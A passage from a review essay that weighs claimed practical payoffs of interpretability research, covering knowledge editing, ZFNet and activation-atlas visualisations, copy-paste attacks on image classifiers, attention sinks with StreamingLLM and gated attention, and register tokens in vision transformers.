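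They then tested 160 places to fine-tune in that model, five in each of its 32 layers. Almost all of them worked for the edited facts, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' conclusion that facts are not stored in a single place. The places that editing researchers had chosen based on tracing were often not the best. The best place varied by model (layer 22 in Llama, layer 6 in Qwen), so the team chose it by trial. The results also support one part of the original account, since the MLP matrix that ROME edits was the most reliable place across layers. The finished method made 100,000 edits without reducing the model's general ability, and its success rate was on average about 34% higher than that of the best specialised editors.

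This seriously weakens the claim that ROME and MEMIT beat the simpler method, fine-tuning, because the 2022 comparisons had used weak versions of it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for targeted editing, in models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing it from left to right. Targeted edits carried over to paraphrases much better than edits made by constrained fine-tuning, and after 500 targeted edits the model scored 76.2 on general tasks, against 76.3 before. But constrained fine-tuning is the kind that had looked weak in 2022, so the improved recipe might have done better.

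### Putting the fact in the prompt

The simplest method is to keep new facts in a text file, have a program find the ones relevant to each question, and add them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Ren and colleagues compared one such system, SCR, with editing methods on several models. The table gives their results for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. "Follow-on questions" require the model to reason from the new fact, for example by reversing it.

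| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Follow-on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| ROME, edits in sequence | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit, edits in sequence | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR, facts in sequence | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

SCR also did better than every weight-editing method tested on the other models. After 100 ROME edits, the reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics problems was close to zero, while AlphaEdit barely reduced it. Edited reasoning models also often reverted to the old fact while working through a question.

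Their comparison leaves out the improved fine-tuning recipe, so it shows that prompting beats ROME and related methods but not that it beats every way of changing the weights. Prompting makes answers slower, because the system has to search for facts and process a longer prompt for every question, while an edited model runs as fast as before. It also cannot remove a fact from the weights, which matters if the fact is private. Even so, Ren and colleagues found that adding a fact to a text store was the quicker way to make an update. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a refined version of prompting that keeps the model frozen and adds worked examples to the prompt, including some that restate the new fact.

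There is no public evidence that any company has used ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit to update a model that its customers use. This doesn't prove that none has, but the test results give companies few reasons to try. In early 2025, Yang, Sun and colleagues wrote that the usefulness of model editing in real applications was unexplored. Sharkey and colleagues listed editing a model's parameters among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, and thought the field still had "considerable distance to cover" on most of them. Using steering vectors to change a model's activations while it runs is a separate technique with its own results.

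## Visualising image classifiers: ZFNet and activation atlases

The earliest payoff that Potts cites comes from making pictures of what the parts of an image classifier respond to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used such pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to redesign the leading image classifier, and their version, later known as ZFNet, made fewer mistakes. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of picture to find objects that fool a classifier when someone pastes them into a photograph. Engineers could use both results, but it is less clear that the researchers needed the pictures to get them.

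### From an activation back to pixels

The leading classifier was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. The competition allowed five guesses per picture, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 16.4% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

AlexNet is a convolutional network whose early layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that move across the picture a few pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. At every stop, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results to produce an activation. A filter whose weights go from high to low gives a high activation wherever the picture has a matching edge from light to dark. Later layers apply filters to the activations of earlier ones. After some layers, the network keeps only the largest activation in each small block, a step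 called max pooling.

A first-layer filter works directly on pixels, so anyone can print its weights as a small picture. Filters in later layers work on other activations, and printing their weights reveals very little. Zeiler and Fergus got round this by running the network backwards:

1. Show the network a picture and record its activations.
2. Choose one activation to study and set all the others in its layer to zero.
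3. Undo any max pooling. Pooling discards the smaller activations, so the method notes where each largest one came from on the way up and puts it back there on the way down.
4. Set negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
5. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which gives an estimate of the activations in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the result is an image.

The reconstructed image looks like a fragment of the original picture that contains only what caused the activation. For example, one feature in the fifth layer responded strongly to nine photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

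A feature that responds strongly does not necessarily decide the label. In another test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and watched how the output changed. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to writing on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. The finding about the wheel came from behavioural testing.

### What the pictures showed in AlexNet

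When Zeiler and Fergus visualised AlexNet's first two layers, they noticed two faults. Most first-layer filters responded to either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, meaning false patterns caused by sampling fine detail too sparsely, like the shimmer of a striped shirt on television. They blamed the aliasing on the first layer's stride of 4 pixels.

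They therefore cut the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7. Halving the stride applies each filter at about four times as many positions. The new network's first-layer filters were more distinct, and the aliasing was gone. The table gives error rates on 50,000 validation pictures. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which its first five guesses are all wrong.

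| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Krizhevsky and colleagues reported it | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| New filter size and stride | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The same, with wider middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |

They combined six of their networks and cut top-5 error on the competition's test pictures to 14.8%. This was the best published result until the 2013 competition, so Potts is right to call the classifier state-of-the-art.

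The 1.6-point improvement may not come entirely from the first-layer change. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split AlexNet across two graphics cards and left out some connections in the middle layers. Zeiler and Fergus restored those connections and also used a stride of 2 in the second layer. They did not report results for a network with only the first-layer change.

The new visualisation method also deserves credit for only part of the diagnosis. Printing first-layer filters, already common practice, was enough to show the gap between fine and coarse patterns. Only the aliasing in the second layer required running the network backwards. Ordinary pictures of the first-layer filters also showed that a few of them grew during training until they dominated the rest. Zeiler and Fergus fixed this by limiting the size of each filter's weights, a step they called crucial. An engineer could have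 spotted the problem from a list of those sizes.

### Whether trying several sizes would have worked

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that without understanding how networks work, designing better ones "is reduced to trial-and-error". But they used trial and error themselves, training ten other variants of the two networks with layers removed or resized. One of these changes, widening the middle layers, produced the further gain in the last row of the table.

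Zeiler and Fergus could have treated the first layer in the same way. Only a handful of filter sizes and strides are plausible. By 2011, researchers had compared several in single-layer networks and found that sampling the image densely was critical to good accuracy. The visualisations of AlexNet suggested smaller filters and a smaller stride, but not how much smaller. Zeiler and Fergus reported no results for other sizes, so 7 × 7 with a stride of 2 may not be the best choice.

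Training ZFNet took about 12 days on one graphics card, and a designer could vary dozens of settings. A visualisation that helped the designer choose which setting to change first could save months of computing.

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, later made such experiments much faster. They shrank the pictures to 128 pixels across, which let them train a network much like AlexNet in a day, and checked that three popular designs still ranked in the same order. They then varied one setting at a time. Pooling methods that kept more spatial detail were more accurate but slower, and one would expect a smaller stride to have the same effect. But they did not vary the size of the first-layer filters, so their results do not settle the question.

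Trying several sizes would very probably have led to the same change but taken more computing time, so the payoff was mainly fewer training runs.

Other designers soon used similar settings. The more accurate of the two networks in *OverFeat* (2013), which appeared a month later, had 7 × 7 first-layer filters with a stride of 2. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) describes one network with the smaller filters and stride, which it says had been "shown to be beneficial", and another that kept a stride of 4 for speed. Few claimed payoffs of interpretability from before 2024 have such clear evidence of adoption.

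The visualisation method itself did less well. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that it does not always work in networks without max pooling and did not produce sharp images for the higher layers of the network tested. The paper proposes a replacement based on the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the activation. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) makes a more general criticism, that the people who invent a visualisation method are usually the ones who interpret its pictures, and they do so by visual inspection. This applies less to Zeiler and Fergus than to most, because they could point to a lower error rate.

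### How an activation atlas is built

An activation atlas is a map of the activations that a network produces across a large collection of pictures. Carter and colleagues studied InceptionV1, the classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2014. They built each atlas as follows:

1. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network. For each one, they recorded the activations of all the neurons in one layer at one randomly chosen place in the picture. This gave a million lists of, for example, 512 numbers.
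2. A program placed each list as a point on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. They drew a grid over the map and averaged the lists in each square.
4. For each square, they used feature visualisation, the method later applied to CLIP's neurons, to generate an artificial image that produces roughly the average activations.
5. They labelled each square with the category that its activations most supported.

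For step 5, they estimated the influence of a list of activations h on the network's score for category c as

influence(h, c) = h · ∇ₕ score(c)

This method multiplies each activation by the rate at which the score rises as that activation increases, then adds up the results. It is an approximation except in the layer just before the output, where the score is a weighted sum of the activations.

Across an atlas of a middle layer, the images changed from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and water. Carter and colleagues also made atlases for single categories by keeping only the activations that mattered to each category. The atlas for "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water, but the windows counted even more strongly towards "streetcar" than towards "fireboat".

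### Pasting one object into a picture of another

The faults appeared when they compared two easily confused categories on the same map, with activations that favoured one category on the left and those that favoured the other on the right. On the map of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic, which the network associated most strongly with steam locomotives. The network seemed to use the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. When they pasted something similar into a photograph of a snorkeller, the label moved towards "scuba diver".

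In the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one detector on the shark side seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

In the third example, noodles counted towards "wok" and against "frying pan". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan was less effective than the other two attacks. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training pictures contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. This is the clearest example of a classifier relying on something incidental, since a frying pan with noodles in it is still a frying pan. Later typographic attacks on CLIP worked in much the same way, using a written word instead of a pasted object.

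To measure how often such attacks worked, they tried ten pasted images for each example on 1,000 photographs of the original category. About 2 in 5 photographs changed to the intended label, rising to about 1 in 2 when they used the best size and corner for each pasted image. They also pasted in random noise to check that the labels were not changing merely because the objects covered part of the photograph. The photographs came from the network's own training set, so the test does not measure how well the attack works on new pictures.

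Carter and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one network, that not every comparison revealed a usable object, and that computer-generated patches fooled networks far more reliably. They thought a different approach would probably find usable objects more systematically. But they also said that the atlas had revealed the attacks "before we knew to look for them", a stronger claim for interpretability than the evidence on CLIP supports.

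A tester could have thought of noodles by looking through photographs of woks, but probably would not have tried adding a baseball to a picture of a whale. No fix followed, and Carter and colleagues called atlases "inadequate" for helping researchers improve a network step by step, partly because nobody can usefully compare the atlases of two slightly different networks.

### The same search without reading the pictures

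Stephen Casper, the critic of interpretability's usefulness, also worked on the more systematic approach. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, introduced a program called SNAFUE that finds objects to paste without a person interpreting anything along the way. To find objects that make cats, say, look like dogs to a classifier, it works like this:

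1. An image generator produces artificial patches that push any photograph of a cat towards the label "dog".
2. The program runs these patches and 265,457 ordinary images through the classifier, and records the activations in the layer just before the output.
3. It picks the 300 ordinary images whose activations are most similar to those of the artificial patches, leaving out images for which "dog" is already among the classifier's top ten labels.
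4. It pastes each one at random places into 50 photographs of cats and keeps the ten that raise the classifier's confidence in "dog" the most.

Casper and colleagues knew of nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, three of them from the activation atlas work. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pairs of categories. In most cases the patches were similar to the ones people had found, but some were of new kinds. SNAFUE was used on a different network, ResNet18, which suggests that these weaknesses are not unique to InceptionV1.

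They then searched 5,000 pairs of similar categories and found hundreds of weaknesses that a person could easily describe. Cats made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Both errors probably reflect the training pictures. Other errors, such as black-and-white birds changing the label to "killer whale", seemed to come from how the network represents things.

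Of the 50,000 patches from this search, 6.9% fooled the classifier on at least half the photographs. Control patches, cut from photographs of the target category itself, did so 10.4% of the time. The higher rate is expected, but the control patches don't show which unrelated objects confuse the classifier. SNAFUE struggled with dissimilar categories. Only one of 1,000 patches meant to make clothing look like traffic-related objects worked at least half the time. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes that no earlier work had managed this between unrelated categories either, at least with a patch that works across a whole category.

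SNAFUE relies on the network's activations, so it is not behavioural testing. But it uses them only to measure similarity and doesn't require knowing what any neuron does, so for the purposes of this dispute it counts as a simpler method than reading an atlas. People still have to look at the results and say what the patches have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step with an image-captioning program and ChatGPT, but a person was clearly better. They suggested using the patches as training data to repair the classifier, but left this to future work.

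### Real photographs against synthetic images

Both the atlas and much other work on image classifiers rely on the assumption that a synthetic image helps people understand what a neuron responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used feature maps from InceptionV1, where a feature map is the activations of one filter across a whole picture. Each participant saw reference images for one feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic or the real photographs that activated the feature map most and least. Guessing would be right half the time.

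| Test | Real photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 participants, 18 reference images | 92% | 82% |
| 23 participants, 18 reference images | 91% | 72% |
| 23 participants, one reference image | 73% | about 65% |

Participants were also more confident with real photographs, and those in the smaller group gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people.

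Casper had complained that published visualisations look much clearer than typical ones. Borowski and colleagues found that people did only slightly better on feature maps hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cherry-picking therefore doesn't seem to explain why synthetic images had looked useful.

Borowski and colleagues' test favours real photographs in one respect, since participants also had to judge real photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people who explain classifiers mostly want to know how they behave on natural pictures. The test also used photographs from the extremes of each feature map's range, which makes the task easier than most real uses. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to nine networks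 and more than 130,000 answers. Real photographs helped more for every network, and the units of newer, more accurate networks were no easier to understand than those of InceptionV1.

Defenders reply that nobody proposed replacing photographs with synthetic images, and that researchers normally look at both. When Casper cited the result in 2023, a reader objected that the two kinds of image provide different information. For example, the photographs that excite a neuron may all show dogs' faces, while a synthetic image may show that the neuron responds only to the eyes. Casper accepted that synthetic images can add to photographs, but still thought the field should have relied less on intuition and more on tests with concrete tasks.

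Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, had already tested this reply. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a square patch in a different place on each, and asked people which copy would activate a unit more. Synthetic images should help with this task if they show exactly what a unit responds to. People were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% of the time with synthetic ones. They did about as well with real photographs, or with a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, as with synthetic images alone. Choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time.

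Combining the two kinds of image therefore did not help in the one task designed to show a benefit. However, these experiments tested single units, whereas an atlas shows combinations of neurons, and they asked people to predict an activation, not to discover something unexpected. To test whether the synthetic images made the atlas more useful, someone would have to build one from real photographs and see whether people still spotted the baseball.

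### Later uses of the atlas

Researchers have mostly used atlases to study networks. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) adapts the technique to a single feature, mapping the images that excite it alongside those that suppress it.

The most practical recent use is in medicine. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, built atlases for a model that classifies microscope images of tissue, and asked four pathologists to label the squares. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the pathologists was 0.82 for broad groups of cancers and 0.58 for tissue types, but only 0.11 for eleven specific cancers.

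Gustav and colleagues argue that the low figure reflects how hard these cancers are to tell apart, since the pathologists also disagreed more about real images of them. But synthetic images lost information even on the easier task of labelling tissue types, where the pathologists' agreement was 0.75 for real scans and 0.31 for synthetic images showing what the model associated with each type. Gustav and colleagues recommend treating the images as exploratory summaries, not as causal explanations of the model's decisions, and they did not use the images to change the model.

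## Attention sinks and register tokens

In September 2023, two groups of researchers each published a paper describing an odd pattern in transformer attention and a remedy for it. In language models, attention heads put much of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens were. In image models, a few patches of plain background drew attention that would have been more useful elsewhere. Engineers have adopted both remedies, which is rare among the claimed payoffs of interpretability. But neither group reverse-engineered an algorithm, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the work was interpretability or ordinary debugging.

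### Why heads attend to the first tokens

An attention head gives every token it can see a score, then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the score of token i. Softmax weights are all above zero and add up to one, so a head must distribute all its attention even when it has nothing to contribute. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy if the current token has not appeared earlier in the text.

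Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that most of the spare attention goes to the start of the text. They averaged attention scores in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, over 256 short texts, and in every layer above the second, heads attended heavily to the first token. They called such tokens attention sinks. They argued that training can easily turn the first token into a sink because every later token can attend to it, while only the tokens after a middle token can attend to that one.

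Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured attention in a later model with 15 billion parameters in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, and found that an average of 46.7% went to the first token, and 83% in one layer.

### Keeping four tokens

Xiao and colleagues wanted a chat assistant that could run all day. But a transformer's KV cache grows with the text, and most models do badly on texts longer than those they trained on. Engineers had two cheap ways of limiting the text:

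- Windowing keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache. It is fast, but the model's predictions can fall apart as soon as the first token drops out.
- Recomputation rebuilds the cache from the recent tokens every time the model produces a new one. The predictions stay good, but the process is very slow.

Attention sinks explain why windowing, which keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache, fails. Suppose a head gives 83% of its attention to the first token. When that token leaves the cache, softmax divides the 83% among the remaining tokens, and each gets about six times its usual weight. Later layers then receive a very different mixture from the one they received in training.

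Xiao and colleagues' StreamingLLM permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens, alongside those of a sliding window of recent tokens. It also numbers tokens by their position in the cache rather than in the full text, so distances between tokens never exceed the cache size. The model's weights stay the same. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, with a 1,024-token cache.

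| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

In the last row, the researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. This worked nearly as well as keeping the original tokens, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning.

The collapse was smaller in some other models. Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 17.90 with none of the first tokens kept and 12.12 with one. Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 3,359.95 with none to 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four, and keeping eight made almost no further difference.

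On texts of 20,000 tokens, StreamingLLM nearly matched the perplexity of recomputation and generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast, though plain windowing is also fast. Its perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. Xiao and colleagues also strung exam questions together into one long stream. On the harder of two question sets, the chat version of Llama-2-7B got 1.39% right with windowing and 55.03% with StreamingLLM, compared with 53.16% when it answered each question separately.

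A model that runs this way can continue indefinitely, but it cannot use anything that has left the window. Xiao and colleagues stressed that they had not lengthened the model's context. In their test of memory, the answer always appeared 20 lines before the question.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" also reports training two 160-million-parameter models, one in the ordinary way and one with a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text to serve as a sink. With one early token in the cache, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.49 and the model with the placeholder 18.01. The placeholder did not hurt performance on standard language tests, and the paper recommends it for future models.

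Xiao and colleagues visualised the attention weights to find out why the models broke, and the weights made it fairly obvious that the first tokens should stay in the cache. Behavioural testing could also have taken an engineer a long way, since perplexity jumps when the first token leaves the cache, and someone who noticed that might have tried keeping it. According to Xiao and colleagues, widely used software for running language models, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, has adopted their method, StreamingLLM.

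### Later explanations of sinks

Softmax explains why attention has to go somewhere, but not what sinks do for a model. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token has nothing before it to attend to, so attention never adds information from other tokens to it. It also cites Barbero and colleagues' proposal that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens, which might otherwise make the tokens' activations too similar. On this account, attending to the sink does almost nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a rival view, in which the sink token carries global information that shapes the model's output.

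Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, note that the two views predict the same pattern of attention. Attention weights alone therefore cannot show which view is right.

Several groups have intervened on models to study attention sinks. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace sinks to the step in which a head averages information from several tokens. Averaging tends to even out differences, but the first token has only itself to average, so its activations vary more than those of later tokens. A few neurons then greatly amplify this difference. To test this explanation, they changed which tokens could attend to which, and separately increased the variance of chosen tokens. Each change created sinks at whatever position they chose.

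Sinks often come with massive activations, a few numbers in a token's activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that shrinking these activations generally weakened the sinks. But Qiu and colleagues trained models that kept a substantial sink even though the massive activations were mostly gone, so sinks do not require them.

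Rizwan and colleagues trained four language models of about a million parameters each. Changing the training objective but not the architecture removed almost all of the attention sink. This is consistent with softmax being a cause, since softmax makes a sink possible and the training objective determines whether learning one helps the model. Results from models this small may not hold for large ones.

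### Letting a head attend to nothing

If sinks exist because a head cannot switch itself off, an obvious remedy is to let it. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the bottom of the softmax formula, so that the weights could add up to less than one. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a small model and found that it only partly removed the need for other sinks. OpenAI later used a more flexible version in two open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head learns its own number s:

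wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share belonging to s without scaling up the remaining weights, so the head adds almost nothing when s is much larger than the scores. The paper also describes training further gates on attention to protect models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

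According to the model card, the design lets heads "pay no attention to any tokens". The card cites Miller's proposal and Xiao and colleagues' work. Developers rarely document a design's origins this clearly. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a reported gain in training stability. These models still have sinks, however. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that the sink in gpt-oss-20b appears and disappears between layers, probably because only every other layer can attend to the whole text.

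Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate after the attention step:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the input to the attention layer, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate value near zero suppresses the head's output for the current token. The comparison covered more than 30 variants, and the table shows four of the models with 15 billion parameters. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

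| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.1% |
| On the values, before attention | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.2% |

The shared gate left about two-thirds of the sink in place but achieved 85% of the improvement in perplexity, so removing the sink cannot be the main reason gates help with ordinary text. Qiu and colleagues think a large part of the benefit comes from the gate adding a nonlinear step between two matrix multiplications that would otherwise be equivalent to one.

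The more plausible benefit of removing sinks is better performance on long texts. On RULER, a long-context test, models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). When the researchers stretched the models to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suggested that the ungated model relied on sinks that did not adapt to the change, but acknowledged having no rigorous explanation. The gate also let them train at learning rates that made ungated models unstable, and added less than 2% to the running time.

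Interpretability deserves less credit for the gate than for StreamingLLM. Neural networks have long used gates, and Bondarenko and colleagues had already added them to attention in 2023 so that heads could do nothing without producing the extreme activations that made models hard to compress. Qiu and colleagues found the best position for a gate by training many versions and comparing their scores. They then examined attention weights to understand why it worked.

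Large released models now use the gate. Alibaba Cloud says that Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses it, and Raschka, in *gated attention*, describes a repeating pattern of three layers with a less compute-intensive kind of attention followed by one gated layer. *Qwen3.5* (2026) describes a successor with 397 billion parameters that builds on the same design. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context, lists gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers.

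According to Rizwan and colleagues, nobody seems to have published a measurement of the sinks in Kimi K3. In their own small models, the gate did not reproduce the reduction that Qiu and colleagues found. They think scale may explain the difference, and their result is weak evidence against results from models thousands of times larger.

### Spare tokens for image models

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated a failure in DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabeled images. LOST, a program that finds objects in images by comparing a model's internal features, worked well with the first DINO model but surprisingly badly with DINOv2, even though DINOv2 was better at most other tasks. The researchers found bright spots scattered over the background in DINOv2's attention maps.

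The spots were image patches whose tokens had unusually large norms, meaning that their activation vectors were unusually long. Most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150, and these outliers' norms were roughly ten times as large as the rest. The outliers appeared about a third of the way through training, only in the three largest of six model sizes, and mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain sky.

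Darcet and colleagues trained probes on single tokens to find out what information the outliers contained. One probe was trained to predict where in the image the token came from, and others to classify the whole image.

| What the probe had to identify | Ordinary token | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |
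| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% |

An outlier had lost much of the information about its own patch but contained a lot about the whole picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse them to store and process global information. This might help the model overall, but it destroys local detail needed for tasks that require an answer for every part of a picture.

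They therefore added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input. The model learns their starting values, can use them for anything during its calculation, and discards them at the end. They trained three kinds of model, each with four registers and with none. In the segmentation test, the model predicts the category of every pixel, and the score measures overlap with the right answer. In the depth test, it predicts the distance of every point, and the score measures error, so lower is better. The last column gives the percentage of pictures in which LOST located an object correctly.

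| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error | LOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7% |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7% | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8% |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1% | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3% |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8% | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4% |

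A single register removed the visible spots from the attention maps, and no patch had an outlying norm any more. Segmentation improved by at most 1.3 points and depth estimation by at most about 6%. Object discovery with LOST improved much more, except in OpenCLIP, where the features LOST used were already free of the spots. Even with registers, DINOv2 did worse at object discovery than the original DINO, which scored 61.9%. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

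The Memory Transformer, a 2020 design, had used extra tokens for translation. Darcet and colleagues acknowledged this and presented their contribution as the discovery that vision transformers already do something similar, but with patch tokens that are meant to represent parts of the image. An engineer could have tried extra tokens without knowing this, but would have had little reason to, because they barely change ImageNet accuracy.

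### Registers without retraining

Adding registers this way means training the model again from the beginning. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way round this by asking which neurons create the outliers. In one OpenCLIP model, outliers appeared straight after the MLP in layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons there had consistently high activations on them. Their method works as follows:

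1. Find the outliers in a set of pictures, and pick the ten neurons in the early layers with the highest average activation at those positions.
2. Add one blank token to the input.
3. While the model runs, copy each of these neurons' highest activation to the blank token, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The outliers moved to the new blank token. With the same procedure, the researchers could also make them appear on any patches they chose, even in the shape of a heart, while changing random neurons had little effect. Setting the selected neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore needs the outliers somewhere, and the blank token can hold them without harm.

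In DINOv2, the added token raised the segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as with trained registers. It reduced depth error slightly more than trained registers did, and it improved object discovery much more, by about 20 points. Jiang and colleagues also moved outliers onto the written words in typographic attacks to hide the words from the rest of the network, and reported a 43% improvement in robustness.

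Developers can include registers when they train new models. DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, does so, according to *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025). *DINOv3* (2025) compares four registers with two changes to attention, a learned bias and a gate, in a 7-billion-parameter model. The registers worked better, and the gate left some patches with high norms. *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the vision transformer, also includes four registers as a standard component.

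### Interpretability or ordinary debugging

Potts counts both findings as interpretability. He thinks sceptics define the field too narrowly if they accept the analysis but exclude the improvement that follows.

One argument against counting the two 2023 papers as payoffs of interpretability research is that both groups did ordinary debugging. They saw something fail, inspected the intermediate values, found a strange one, guessed at the cause and tried a fix. Xiao and colleagues presented their work as a way to run models efficiently, and Darcet and colleagues presented theirs as an improvement to image features. Neither group said what any particular head computes, and Darcet's group could not fully determine what in a model's training produces the outliers. Clearer attention maps were part of the goal for Darcet's group, though, so they improved interpretability as well as using it.

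I think Potts is right about the label. Both groups examined a network's internals to explain its behaviour, which meets even the narrower definition, and Darcet and colleagues' probes did much more than inspect an attention map. Even if the work is called debugging, it required looking at the internals, because a tester who looked only at DINOv2's ImageNet labels would have seen almost nothing wrong.

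Whether this work counts as interpretability matters because people use its successes to defend other research. If simple inspection counts, two good counterexamples appeared a month after Charbel-Raphaël claimed, in August 2023, that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. They don't answer Stephen Casper's complaint, because he was mainly criticising attempts to reverse-engineer networks and already knew of useful work outside that branch. StreamingLLM involved no circuits, so its success gives funders little reason to support circuit analysis.

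These cases do support the simpler practice of looking at attention weights and activations whenever a model misbehaves. In an online discussion of the state-space model Mamba, one participant similarly cited attention sinks as an example of "shallow" interpretability, which they said helps AI capabilities more directly than mechanistic interpretability does, especially by making models faster. Neel Nanda's team has since adopted a similar rule of trying the simplest methods first.

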